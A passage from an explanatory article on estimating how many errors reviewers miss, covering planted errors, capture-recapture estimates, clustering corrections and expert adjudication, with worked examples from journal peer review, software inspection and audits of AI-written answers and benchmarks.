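Training made only a small difference. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the research up to 2022, also found only a slight improvement in error detection, with low confidence.

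A reviewer can also see an error and not mention it. In an earlier test, Richard Smith, then editor of the BMJ, planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. One of them later explained their low count in a letter in Times Higher Education, *Peer review not yet sunk*. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, advised that the paper would probably never be publishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but the editors never asked for one.

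Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection. But early stopping can't account for all the misses, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had less reason to stop and still found fewer errors overall. The most commonly reported error was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Asking reviewers to list every error they can find would make the count easier to interpret.

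The trial also had no controls. Every reviewer received papers with planted errors, so the results can't show how often the same people would have objected to sound methods.

### Estimating how many errors remain

A team that reviews its own report or program usually wants to know how many real errors are left in it. Planted errors can provide an estimate. Suppose the team plants S errors, and its reviewers find s of them along with n natural errors, meaning errors that were already there. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about the same share, s/S, of both. Dividing n by that share gives

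estimated number of natural errors = nS/s

For example, if reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, so they missed about 20.

The estimate is rough when S is small. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the Wilson interval for the share they find runs from 39% to 78%. This puts the natural total between about 38 and 78, without allowing for chance in the number of natural errors found. If reviewers found all 20 planted errors, the formula would estimate zero missed errors, but by the rule of three they could still be missing roughly 15%. If they found none, the formula would divide by zero.

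The n errors must also be genuine. If 6 of the 30 reports turn out to be false alarms, then n is 24, the estimated total falls to 40 and the number missed falls to 16. Someone therefore has to check each report before counting it in n.

Calculating the total separately for each type of error can change the answer. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 wrong numbers and 10 faults of logic, and the reviewers found 9 of the wrong numbers and 3 of the faults of logic. Suppose also that the 30 natural errors they found were 18 wrong numbers and 12 faults of logic.

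| Type | Planted | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Estimated natural total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 10 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Faults of logic | 10 | 3 | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Both, added up | 20 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The estimated number of missed errors rises from 20 to 30, and nearly all of them are logic errors. The single calculation gave too low an estimate because two-thirds of the natural errors were of the harder type, compared with half of the planted ones.

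Even within one type, natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. If r is the chance of finding a natural error divided by the chance of finding a planted one, the estimated total becomes nS/(rs). In the original example, an r of 0.5 gives a total of 100, of which the reviewers have missed 70. The counts S, s and n are the same whether r is 1 or 0.5, so we can't determine r from them.

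A team that doesn't plant errors can borrow a detection rate, but this also requires an assumption, namely that the rate applies to its own reviewers. O'Beirne puts the efficiency of informal inspection at around 50% and says it takes a formal process to reach 75%. If a team found 30 errors, those rates imply totals of 60 and 40. A team can also estimate the total without planting errors by comparing what two reviewers found.

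### Why real errors can be harder to find

Venkat and Anjali's study allows a test of the formula because they had labels for both the system's real mistakes and their planted ones. The checks that relied on the AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, depending on the type, and the fixed rules stopped all of theirs. The full score stopped only 43.7% of the answers that the system had really got wrong. It also stopped 35.7% of correct answers, so a real error made an answer only slightly more likely to be stopped.

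Across all eight kinds of planted error, the score withheld 426 of the 480 answers, or 89%. It also withheld about 179 of the 410 answers that were really wrong. The formula then gives an estimated total of 179 × 480 / 426, or about 202 wrong answers. That implies 23 were missed, but the true number was about 231, so r was about 0.5, as in the second version of the example. Using only the four kinds of error that the AI judge checks for raises the estimated total to about 231, still far below 410.

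Another AI model produced the labels, and a rebuilt version of it later relabelled as right many answers that the original had marked wrong, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the score still stopped only 54.8% of wrong answers on Spider, a second benchmark that Venkat and Anjali labelled with the rebuilt version.

One likely reason for the gap is that Venkat and Anjali planted the errors that the checks were designed to catch. The system rarely made some of these errors itself, such as using a table that doesn't exist. Venkat and Anjali consider the confident misreading a more serious problem. In this kind of error, the system writes a valid query on real tables, but the query answers a different question. In their example, the system counts a company's sites in one state using a location column that staff stopped filling in years ago. The query returns 2 when the true answer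 is 213, but it breaks no rule. The same problem can arise with human reviewers if a team copies its planted errors from the ones that past reviews caught, because reviewers already know how to find those kinds of error.

There is less evidence on how well people find natural errors, because someone has to find the errors first. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) used a published heart study in which they had already found 37 discrepancies (pairs of statements that could not both be true). In one case, the report gave a percentage that was impossible for a group of 200 patients. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in its tables and figures.

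The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Even the easiest one was missed by 82% of readers. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient had a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

Cole and colleagues' study doesn't prove that natural errors are harder to find than the BMJ's planted ones, which reviewers missed about 70% of the time. Half of the study's readers were medical students, the median reader spent 20 minutes on the task, and inconsistent figures are a different kind of error from bad methods. The study does show that it is hard to make a complete answer key for natural errors, since the readers found two discrepancies that the researchers had missed, bringing the total to 39.

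The rest of a document can also affect how many errors a reviewer finds. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two journals read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main result was that the treatment worked or that it made no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version where it made no difference. A miss rate measured on papers with null results may therefore be too low for papers with positive ones.

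### Clues that give planted errors away

Some planted errors are easy to find because they look out of place. Nusrat tested for this with a checker that does no calculation and flags only results outside the range of the middle 95% of correct results for that kind of problem. It caught 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of the correct results. A model that catches 40% with a similar false alarm rate has therefore shown almost no ability to check a calculation.

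The simple checker did so well because most of the errors were large. In the main test, 85% of the errors changed the final result by at least 5%, and 55% changed it by more than 20%. Nusrat had good reason to avoid very small errors, since a final answer within the tolerance, usually 1%, would count as correct. But this choice made the errors easier to find than subtle mistakes.

One planted error was to leave out a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient, which changes the treatment setting by only 3.0% to 6.5%. The main test contained only one case of this error, so Nusrat made 20 more. Claude Opus 5.5, shown only the final results, had caught 99% of planted errors in the main test but accepted 6 of these 20. GPT-6 Luna, shown the full working, had caught 90% but accepted at least 16 of the 20. An average over many large errors would have hidden both weaknesses.

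The wording can also give an error away. If someone changes a figure in a table but not in the text, a reviewer can find the contradiction without understanding the subject. In Nusrat's worked calculations, every later step follows from the planted error. After altering a query, Venkat and Anjali ran it and had the model rewrite its answer from the new data. Ebadian and colleagues kept their edits short, changing a median of 2% of the text, and used automated checks to reject any pair with unnatural prose or other signs of tampering. Another check is to ask people who don't know the subject to pick out the altered copies. If they do better than chance, the copies contain clues.

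### Many errors in few documents

Planting ten errors in each of ten documents produces 100 chances to miss an error, but usually much less information than 100 separate documents would. A reviewer who is tired, or who doesn't understand a document's subject, may miss all ten of its errors together. Statisticians call this clustering. To allow for it, they divide the number of errors by a design effect:

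effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of errors in each document and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a document are. If ρ is 0, they are unrelated, and if it is 1, reviewers find either all of a document's errors or none. With ten errors per document and a ρ of 0.3, the 100 errors are worth only about 27 independent ones. If reviewers find 60 of the 100, the interval for their sensitivity runs from about 41% to 76%, instead of 50% to 69%.

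In the BMJ trial, error detection clustered by reviewer. If each reviewer had independently had a 29% chance of finding each of the nine major errors in the first paper, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 1.4. Houghton reports that it was 1.9. The variance was therefore about twice what independence predicts, so each reviewer's nine results carried only as much information as four or five independent ones. The trial also used only three papers, with 27 major errors in total. With hundreds of reviewers, it can precisely estimate how often people notice those 27 errors, but not how often they would notice errors in other papers.

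*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) describes a result that disappeared after a correction for clustering. Kwon tested versions of an AI code reviewer on eight cases with planted defects, running each version three times per case. A version that reviewed the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, and a version that reviewed it once found it in 14.

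If the 24 runs were independent, the p-value would be 0.017, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equally good. But repeated runs on the same case tended to end the same way. Kwon tested four versions three times on each of eight cases. In 21 of the 32 combinations of version and case, the version found the defect all three times or missed it all three times. If the runs had been independent, with each version keeping its overall success rate, only about 14 combinations would have come out that way.

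Kwon therefore treated each case, not each run, as one observation. If the two versions are equally good, swapping their results on any case should make no difference on average. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to swap or not swap the results of eight cases, and the corrected p-value of 0.0625 is the share of these that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. A simpler calculation gives the same number. The two-pass version did better on five cases, worse on none and equally well on three, and the chance of five untied cases all going the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

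A second comparison, between another two-pass version and an outside tool, went from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon withdrew both claims of a difference. Eight cases are too few to detect anything but a very large difference, so the results don't show that the versions are equally good. Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 cases are needed, and running the same cases more times wouldn't solve the problem.

### Reviewers who expect planted errors

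Reviewers who know they are being tested may search harder than usual. Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers that the papers were part of a study, and note that this could have made the reviewers more careful or, because the task was artificial, less careful. Some reviewers found the original articles while looking up related work. A few of them assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted it and "looked harder for errors". Fourteen errors also made the papers much worse than those the BMJ normally sent out for review, which could have raised suspicion even among reviewers who hadn't found the originals.

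AI models also do better when they know there is a flaw to find. Ebadian and colleagues took 896 difficult pairs of experiment designs and told two models that one design in each pair contained a flaw. Both models chose the sounder design more often than when asked only which one was better. Naming the type of flaw helped even more. A human reviewer who learns that a document contains planted errors gets the same kind of hint.

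Readers who know that errors exist may still miss them. Cole and colleagues told their readers to look for discrepancies, but only 30% later described searching both main tables for them. Cole and colleagues expect detection to be even worse in normal reading, without that instruction. A miss rate from an announced test is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

To measure how vigilant reviewers normally are, an organisation can occasionally plant errors in their regular work. It can tell reviewers that this happens from time to time without saying when. The test is slow because planted errors are rare. If one item in 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer has to check 5,000 items to see 50 of them. The organisation must also record every planted error and remove any that the reviewer misses before anyone uses the work.

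## Estimating missed errors from the overlap between reviewers

If two people search the same document separately, the errors they both find suggest how thorough each one was. A reviewer who finds most of what a colleague found has probably found most of the errors there are. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, uses this overlap to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed.

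### From counting animals to counting errors

Suppose a biologist wants to know how many fish live in a lake. She catches 100, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 80, of which 20 carry a mark. A quarter of the second catch has marks, so about a quarter of all the fish in the lake should have them too. She marked 100 fish, so the lake holds about 400. In symbols, n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second, m the number of marked fish in the second and N the total. Setting m/n₂ equal to n₁/N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

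N = n₁ × n₂ / m

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes how the method came to be used in software. In 1972 Mills applied it to planted errors, which serve as the marked fish. In 1973 Basin applied it without planting errors, by treating the defects one tester found as the marked fish and those a second tester found as the second catch.

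Suppose two reviewers check a long report written by an AI system. The first finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, with 12 errors on both lists. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first reviewer's 24 errors, or 50%. If that rate holds for the whole report, it contains about 20 / 0.5 = 40 errors. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 20, or 60%. The estimated miss rates are therefore 40% for the first reviewer and 50% for the second. Together they found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 errors, which leaves about 8 that neither found.

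El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same result from a table with one empty cell.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 12 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed it | 8 | ? |

If the reviewers work independently, the second reviewer's results should split in the same proportion in both rows. The top row splits evenly, so the bottom row should too, which makes the missing number 8. In general, the missing number is the number of errors only the first reviewer found, multiplied by the number only the second found, divided by the number both found.

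The Lincoln–Petersen estimate tends to be wrong on average when the counts are small, and it divides by zero when the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 25 × 21 / 13 − 1 = 39.4. The usual formula for its variance is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

which gives a standard error of 4.6. The total could therefore be anything from the 32 errors already found to about 48, and the first reviewer's miss rate could be anything from 25% to 50%.

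### What the method assumes

Two raters leave five unknowns and only three frequencies to estimate them from, as the first section showed. Capture–recapture can work with two reviewers because it assumes that neither raises false alarms, which removes two of the unknowns. The reviewers can differ in skill, but the method also assumes that they search the same version of the document independently, that all errors are equally easy to find, and that someone has correctly identified which findings are on both lists.

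False alarms usually raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. Suppose 4 of the findings on each list are not real errors, and none of these is on both lists. The lists then contain 20 and 16 real errors, with 12 on both, so the estimated total falls from 40 to about 27 and the estimated number of missed errors falls from 8 to about 3.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

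The most troublesome assumption is that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose a document has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. The reviewers search independently and raise no false alarms. The average results are as follows.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 20 | 40 |
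| Found by each reviewer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Missed by both | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 errors, when there are 40. Each reviewer caught 16.4 of the other's 20 errors, so each appears to miss 18%, but the true miss rate is 50%. Together they found between 23 and 24 different errors, so less than one appears to be left, but about 16 remain.

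The method fails here because the errors the first reviewer found are not a fair sample of all the errors. Nearly all of those found are easy to spot, so they barely test whether the second reviewer can find harder ones. Biologists have the same problem when they estimate a population by trapping, because old animals that seldom leave their nests are rarely caught.

Estimating the easy and hard errors separately would solve the problem in principle. The formula gives 18 × 18 / 16.2 = 20 for the easy errors and 2 × 2 / 0.2 = 20 for the hard ones. But someone would have to sort the errors correctly by difficulty, and in more than 80% of such documents the two reviewers would have no hard error in common, so the second calculation would require dividing by zero.

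### Reviewers who confer or specialise

Conferring also makes the estimate too low. Suppose the first reviewer of the AI-written report mentions 6 errors that the second had missed, and the second adds them before the two hand in their lists. The second list grows to 26 errors and the overlap to 18, so the estimated total falls from 40 to 24 × 26 / 18, or about 35. The pair has still found only 32 errors, but the estimated number missed has dropped from 8 to about 3. Reviewers should therefore hand in their lists before they discuss the document.

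Dividing the work by specialism has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Suppose a document contains 20 wrong numbers and 20 logical errors. One reviewer finds 80% of the wrong numbers and 20% of the logical errors, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 20 errors, but they share only 6.4 on average, so the formula gives about 62 errors instead of 40. It implies that the pair missed about 29 errors, when they missed only about 6.

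The estimate is generally too low when errors that one reviewer finds easily are also easier for the other to find, and too high when they are harder for the other to find. These effects can cancel out when both are present, but the two reviewers' lists aren't enough to tell whether they have. Reviewers with similar training may also overlook the same errors even if they never confer, which makes the estimate too low.

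### What more reviewers add

With three or more reviewers, an organisation can count how many errors only one person found, how many two people found, and so on. If many of the errors are on only one reviewer's list, there are probably others that nobody found.

Briand and colleagues describe four models for such data. The simplest assumes that all errors are equally hard to find and all reviewers equally good at finding them. The second lets reviewers differ in skill, the third lets errors differ in difficulty, and the fourth allows both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is based on the second model.

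One common estimate for errors of unequal difficulty is the jackknife. In its simplest form, it is

N = D + f₁ × (t − 1)/t

where D is the number of different errors found, f₁ is the number that exactly one reviewer found and t is the number of reviewers. Another is a lower bound derived by the statistician Anne Chao, which also uses f₂, the number of errors that exactly two reviewers found:

N ≥ D + (f₁² / 2f₂) × (t − 1)/t

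With many reviewers the last factor is close to 1, and the simpler of the two versions in *Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) leaves it out. The formula is exact on average, apart from small-sample effects, when all errors are equally hard to find. When some are harder to find than others, the errors that every reviewer missed tend to be the harder ones, and the formula underestimates their number, so it gives a lower bound.

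Suppose four reviewers search the document with 20 easy and 20 hard errors. On average they find 27 different errors, of which about 6 are on only one list and about 2 are on exactly two lists. The jackknife gives 27 + 6 × 3/4 = 31.5, and Chao's bound gives 27 + 9 × 3/4, or about 34. Both estimates are below the true total of 40, but much closer to it than the estimate of 24 from two reviewers.

However, Chao's estimate is unstable when f₂ is small. If chance had put only one error on exactly two lists, the estimate would have been 40.5, and with three such errors it would have been 31.5. With none, the formula divides by zero.

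### Tests on software documents

Briand and colleagues tested these estimates on requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had individually searched eight versions of four documents for defects. Each version had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. For each version, Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more inspectors, calculated the estimates and compared them with the known total.

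| Estimate | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal defects, equal inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Equal defects, unequal inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Unequal defects (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

For two inspectors, the middle row is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. A typical pair would have estimated about 16 defects in a document that had 29. Chao's estimates were closer on average, but with small teams they were occasionally several times too high.

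Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors. With that many, the models that allowed some defects to be easier to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Also allowing for differences between inspectors helped little, perhaps because these inspectors were all experienced. For four or five inspectors, they recommend the jackknife estimator, which rarely failed to produce an estimate and produced extreme overestimates less often than Chao's estimator.

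Because the estimates for small teams were usually too low, Briand and colleagues also tried scaling them up by the typical shortfall on the other documents. This didn't work, because it left estimates that had been far too low still too low and made nearly correct ones too high. It also nearly quadrupled the variance of the jackknife estimate with two inspectors.

These tests were easier than ordinary reviews in two ways. The defects were known in advance, so false alarms couldn't count, and two people had matched different descriptions of the same defect. The true totals may also have been higher than the known ones, since the defects in the NASA documents were those developers had noticed later. In that case, the estimates were even further below the truth than the table shows.

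Few teams can spare four reviewers for one document. Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment*, call this the main problem with capture–recapture. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about using only two reviewers. They simulated inspections of code with 30 defects, varying the difficulty of the defects and the skill of the reviewers, and concluded that Chapman's estimate is the best choice for two reviewers.

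They reached a different conclusion partly because they asked a less demanding question. A team usually wants to know whether to inspect the document again, and a wrong total can still lead to the right decision. In their example, the organisation requires inspectors to find 57% of defects, and they find 20 of 30, or 67%. An estimate 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the share found at 83%. Both shares exceed 57%, so the document correctly passes either way.

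A larger error in the estimate does change the decision. One of their simulated cases has 10 easy defects and 20 hard ones, and each inspector has a 72% chance of finding each easy defect and an 8% chance of finding each hard one. On average the pair finds about 12 of the 30 defects, or 41%. Chapman's formula would estimate a total of roughly 14, which implies that the pair found about 86%, so the document would pass when it should fail. A team that uses only two reviewers therefore needs some reason to believe that the errors they are looking for are about equally hard to find.

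Wang and colleagues found a similar bias with far more people. They studied 218 crowdtesting tasks, in which online workers test a program and report bugs, to work out when a company can stop paying for reports. One method applied the Lincoln–Petersen formula, treating all earlier reports as the first catch and the latest batch as the second. When the company stopped as soon as this method estimated that 80% of the bugs had been found, it had found a median of only 65% of those that workers reported by the end of the task. The true share was probably even lower, since some bugs may never have been reported.

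The jackknife and Chao's estimates did worse than this simple method, possibly because workers came and went as they pleased. The best method was to stop once a fixed number of consecutive reports, usually 18 to 21, had revealed no new bugs, which required no estimate of the total. This found a median of 91% of the bugs for about half the cost.

### The chance that the next error is new

Sometimes the number of remaining errors matters less than how often people will run into them. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses this. If people have made n observations, counting repeats, and s things have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of something new is about s/n.

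In the example with four reviewers, the lists contain 80 findings in total, and 6 errors are on only one list. The estimated chance that another finding would be new is therefore 6/80, or 7.5%. This is close to the true figure of 6.6%, since a fifth reviewer would find 20 errors on average, of which about 1.3 would be new. But 13 errors are still undiscovered after four reviewers. They add little to the estimate because each is so hard to find, so a low estimate doesn't rule out a missed error that could do serious harm.

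Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to deciding whether to release software, treating each report from a test user as one observation. If test users have reported defects 500 times and 10 defects were reported exactly once, the estimate is 10/500, or 2%. The estimate gives more weight to defects that many people encounter, so one fault on the sign-in screen counts for more than ten in an obscure menu.

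They call s/n an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. The method uses defects that have already been found once to represent those that haven't been found. However, a single estimate can easily be too low. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of runs. With 100 observations, this rose to 89% of runs. A company that needs a reliable upper limit has to add a margin for random variation.

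The data must also record how often users encounter each defect. Ordinary bug trackers don't, because people tend to file a defect once however many users it affects. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic crash reports instead, but have so far tested the method only on simulated data. Every observation in those simulations is an encounter with a defect, so s/n is the chance that the next encounter involves a new one. If half of users encounter no defects and the rest encounter one each, a user's chance of encountering a new one is half of s/n.

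The estimate applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If a crash at sign-in kept users out of the rest of the program, fixing it could reveal defects that nobody could have reported before, so the company would need another round of testing.

### Deciding whether two reviewers found the same error

Agreement is easy to see when reviewers mark whole answers right or wrong, but when they write comments, someone has to decide which comments are about the same error. For example, if one reviewer of an AI-written biography writes that a date is wrong and another writes that the order of events makes no sense, they could be describing one error or two.

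The decision matters because the formula divides by m, its smallest number. In the original example, the reviewers had 12 errors in common. If the person comparing the lists misses 4 of these matches, m falls to 8 and the estimated total rises from 40 to 60. If that person instead counts 4 pairs of different errors as matches, m rises to 16 and the estimate falls to 30.

Asking reviewers to mark the exact words that are wrong (span annotation) makes their findings easier to compare, but people often mark different words. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), two online workers checked each short AI-written hotel description against the hotel's details. They marked any faulty words and labelled them as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check.

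Schmidtová and colleagues compared the two sets of annotations using the F1 score, roughly the share of annotations found in both sets. When a match required only overlapping words, the score was 0.34 for hotels with longer details and 0.28 for those with shorter ones. When a match also required the same type of error, the scores were about 0.20 and 0.11.

A rough calculation shows how much the matching rule changes the capture–recapture estimate. For the hotels with longer details, one set had 176 annotations and the other had 154. An F1 of 0.34 corresponds to about 56 matches, which gives a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of about 480 errors in total. The stricter rule leaves about 33 matches, which raises the estimate to over 800.

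Both figures are probably far too high, because many of the annotations were wrong. Experts checked 60 of them and found no real error in 32. If the same share of each set were false alarms, and none matched an annotation in the other set, the first rule would give only about 105 errors. Only 24% of the workers passed the study's attention checks, so more careful reviewers might overlap more.

Selecting better workers doesn't remove the problem, though. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used workers who had passed a qualifying task to check AI-written texts such as weather forecasts and match reports. The researchers reviewed 108 of the workers' annotations and judged 49 fully correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect. They couldn't decide about 7, and in the other 17, the worker had chosen the wrong category. If two annotations must have the same category to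 match, two workers who notice the same problem but label it differently will count as having found two errors.

Reviewers who mark the same words haven't necessarily found the same error either, since they may object to the same sentence for different reasons. When an answer leaves out something important, there may be no words to mark. It is safer to have two people match the findings independently, using a written rule for what counts as the same error, and to estimate the total number of errors under both a strict and a loose reading. If the two totals are far apart, we can't determine from the overlap how many errors remain.

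Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that it is possible to avoid matching altogether if two inspectors check many items. Their method uses only the number of defects that each inspector finds in each item. If both counts tend to be high for the same items, the likely reason is that those items have more defects. The average number of defects per item is then

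(first inspector's average × second inspector's average) / covariance of their counts

where the covariance measures how strongly the counts rise and fall together. The price is that the method needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 10 defects per item and catch rates of 40% and 70%, the standard deviation of this estimate was 2.5 defects with 100 items and 1.0 with 500. A more complicated version of the method is more precise.

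The formula also requires the number of defects per item to follow a Poisson distribution, which arises when defects occur independently at a constant rate. The variance of that number then equals its average. Defects in AI answers are unlikely to fit this distribution, because some questions are much harder than others. If the variance were twice the average, the covariance would double and the estimated number of defects would be half the true number.

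## Expert adjudication as the reference

Another way to measure raters' mistakes is to have experts judge the same items. This method, called adjudication, treats the experts' verdict as the truth and counts a rater as wrong whenever she differs from it. The estimated error rate depends on how the experts reach their verdicts and on which items they see.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to settle disagreements between people who grade medical images. Three or more graders can work separately and let the majority decide. Two can work separately and leave their disagreements to a third, usually more senior, grader. Several can also grade separately, then discuss each disagreement until everyone accepts one grade. A fourth way is to check items against published sources,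 as fact-checkers did in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of chatbots' answers to medical questions.

A single senior judge is the cheapest option, but nobody catches that judge's mistakes. A judge who sees the two earlier answers may also pick one of them when both are wrong. Voting keeps the judges independent, but on a panel of three, two who overlook a detail will outvote the one who noticed it. Discussion lets that judge show the others the detail, but the judges are no longer independent, and a confident member can talk the panel into a mistake. Published sources don't depend on the raters' opinions, but they don't cover everything, and someone still has to interpret them.

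Krause and colleagues compared majority voting with discussion among three retina specialists. The specialists separately graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and then discussed the images they had graded differently. Each specialist alone had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, as judged by the grades they finally agreed on. A majority vote would have caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion. Discussion also revealed that some of the specialists had been using a different rule for a related condition.

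The 88.1% may be too high, because the specialists discussed only the images they had disagreed on. If all three had missed the disease in an image, the final grade was wrong too.

### The errors that both raters make

Adjudicating only disagreements saves money, but it misses every mistake the raters share. Suppose two raters answer yes or no to 1,000 items. Each is wrong on 150, including 80 that both get wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so those 80 items count as agreements.

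| | Second rater right | Second rater wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater right | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| First rater wrong | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The raters disagree on 140 items. A perfect adjudicator who judges only those items will find each rater wrong on 70 of them, which gives an error rate of 7% instead of the true 15%. The corrected dataset will still contain 80 wrong labels, on items where both raters gave the same wrong answer.

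The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreed items as well. If D is the share of items on which the raters disagree and r is the share of agreed items that turn out to be wrong, then

average error rate = D/2 + (1 − D) × r

The first term is D/2 because exactly one of the two raters is wrong in each disagreement. The second term covers the items that both raters get wrong. Here r is 80/860, or 9.3%, so the average error rate is 0.07 + 0.86 × 0.093 = 15%.

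In practice, r is estimated from a sample. If experts check 200 agreed items and find 19 wrong, the estimated average error rate is 15.2%, with an interval of about 12% to 19%. The experts don't need to judge any disagreements to get this estimate, because D/2 is the same whichever rater is right. Judging the disagreements corrects those labels and shows which rater makes more mistakes, but an organisation that wants only the average error rate should spend its experts' time on the agreed items.

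Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, used this remedy in an audit of CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce known software flaws. An AI model sorted all 1,507 tasks twice into five categories, based on whether a task's materials were all about the same flaw. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107. In four of these, the experts rejected both of the model's answers. This can happen when there are more than two possible answers, and it makes D/2 slightly too low.

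Since the same model could easily make the same mistake twice, reviewers also checked 90 of the agreed tasks without seeing its answers, and changed two labels. The sample was deliberately weighted toward tasks that the model had called inconsistent, so 2 in 90 is not the error rate of the agreed tasks. Both mistakes were among the 25 tasks sampled from a category of 149, which is a rate of 8%. If that rate holds for the whole category, about 12 of its labels are wrong, or 0.85% of the 1,400.

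The reviewers checked 40 of the 1,134 tasks that the model had called consistent, the largest category, and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 7.5% of the labels in this category could still be wrong, which would add 85 mistakes. Counting the disagreements as well, the model was wrong on about 4.5% of tasks per round, or about 10% if those 85 mistakes exist.

### Errors in chatbots' medical answers

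Cecil and Freedman's study shows how many errors annotators can miss together. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers read chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and marked the sections that contained factual errors. The annotators disagreed about 402 of the 1,741 sections that made claims and had at least two annotators. They were unanimous on the other 1,339, and found an error in only six of those.

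Cecil and Freedman had medical experts and fact-checkers judge 834 sections, including the 402 disagreements. GPT-5 had flagged errors in another 389 that at least one annotator had passed and none had marked. The other 43 were mostly sections where a misleading prompt should have produced an error but nobody had found one. Some sections went to two experts or two fact-checkers, so we can compare pairs of judges within each group.

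| Pairs of judges | Both found an error | Both found none | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass annotators | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| Medical experts | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| Fact-checkers | 58% | 9% | 33% |

The annotators mostly agreed that there was no error, while the adjudicators mostly agreed that there was one. Much of this difference arises because the annotators read everything and the adjudicators read only sections that someone had reason to suspect. The adjudicators would therefore have found errors more often even if they had applied the same standard.

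A better measure is the share of all known errors that an annotator caught. A single annotator caught 21% of the errors when the medical experts' verdicts were the reference, and 20% when the fact-checkers' verdicts were. GPT-5's results depended heavily on the reference. Only 2% of its alarms were right when judged by the annotators' unanimous labels, compared with 90% when judged by either group of adjudicators.

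However, the adjudicators' final judgments weren't independent of the annotators and GPT-5, whose work they were checking. The adjudicators first judged each section alone, then read the comments that the annotators and GPT-5 had left on it. Some who had seen no error at first changed their minds. The comments may have pointed out real mistakes, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a convincing comment can also be wrong. New runs of GPT-5, whose findings the adjudicators had not seen, scored lower.

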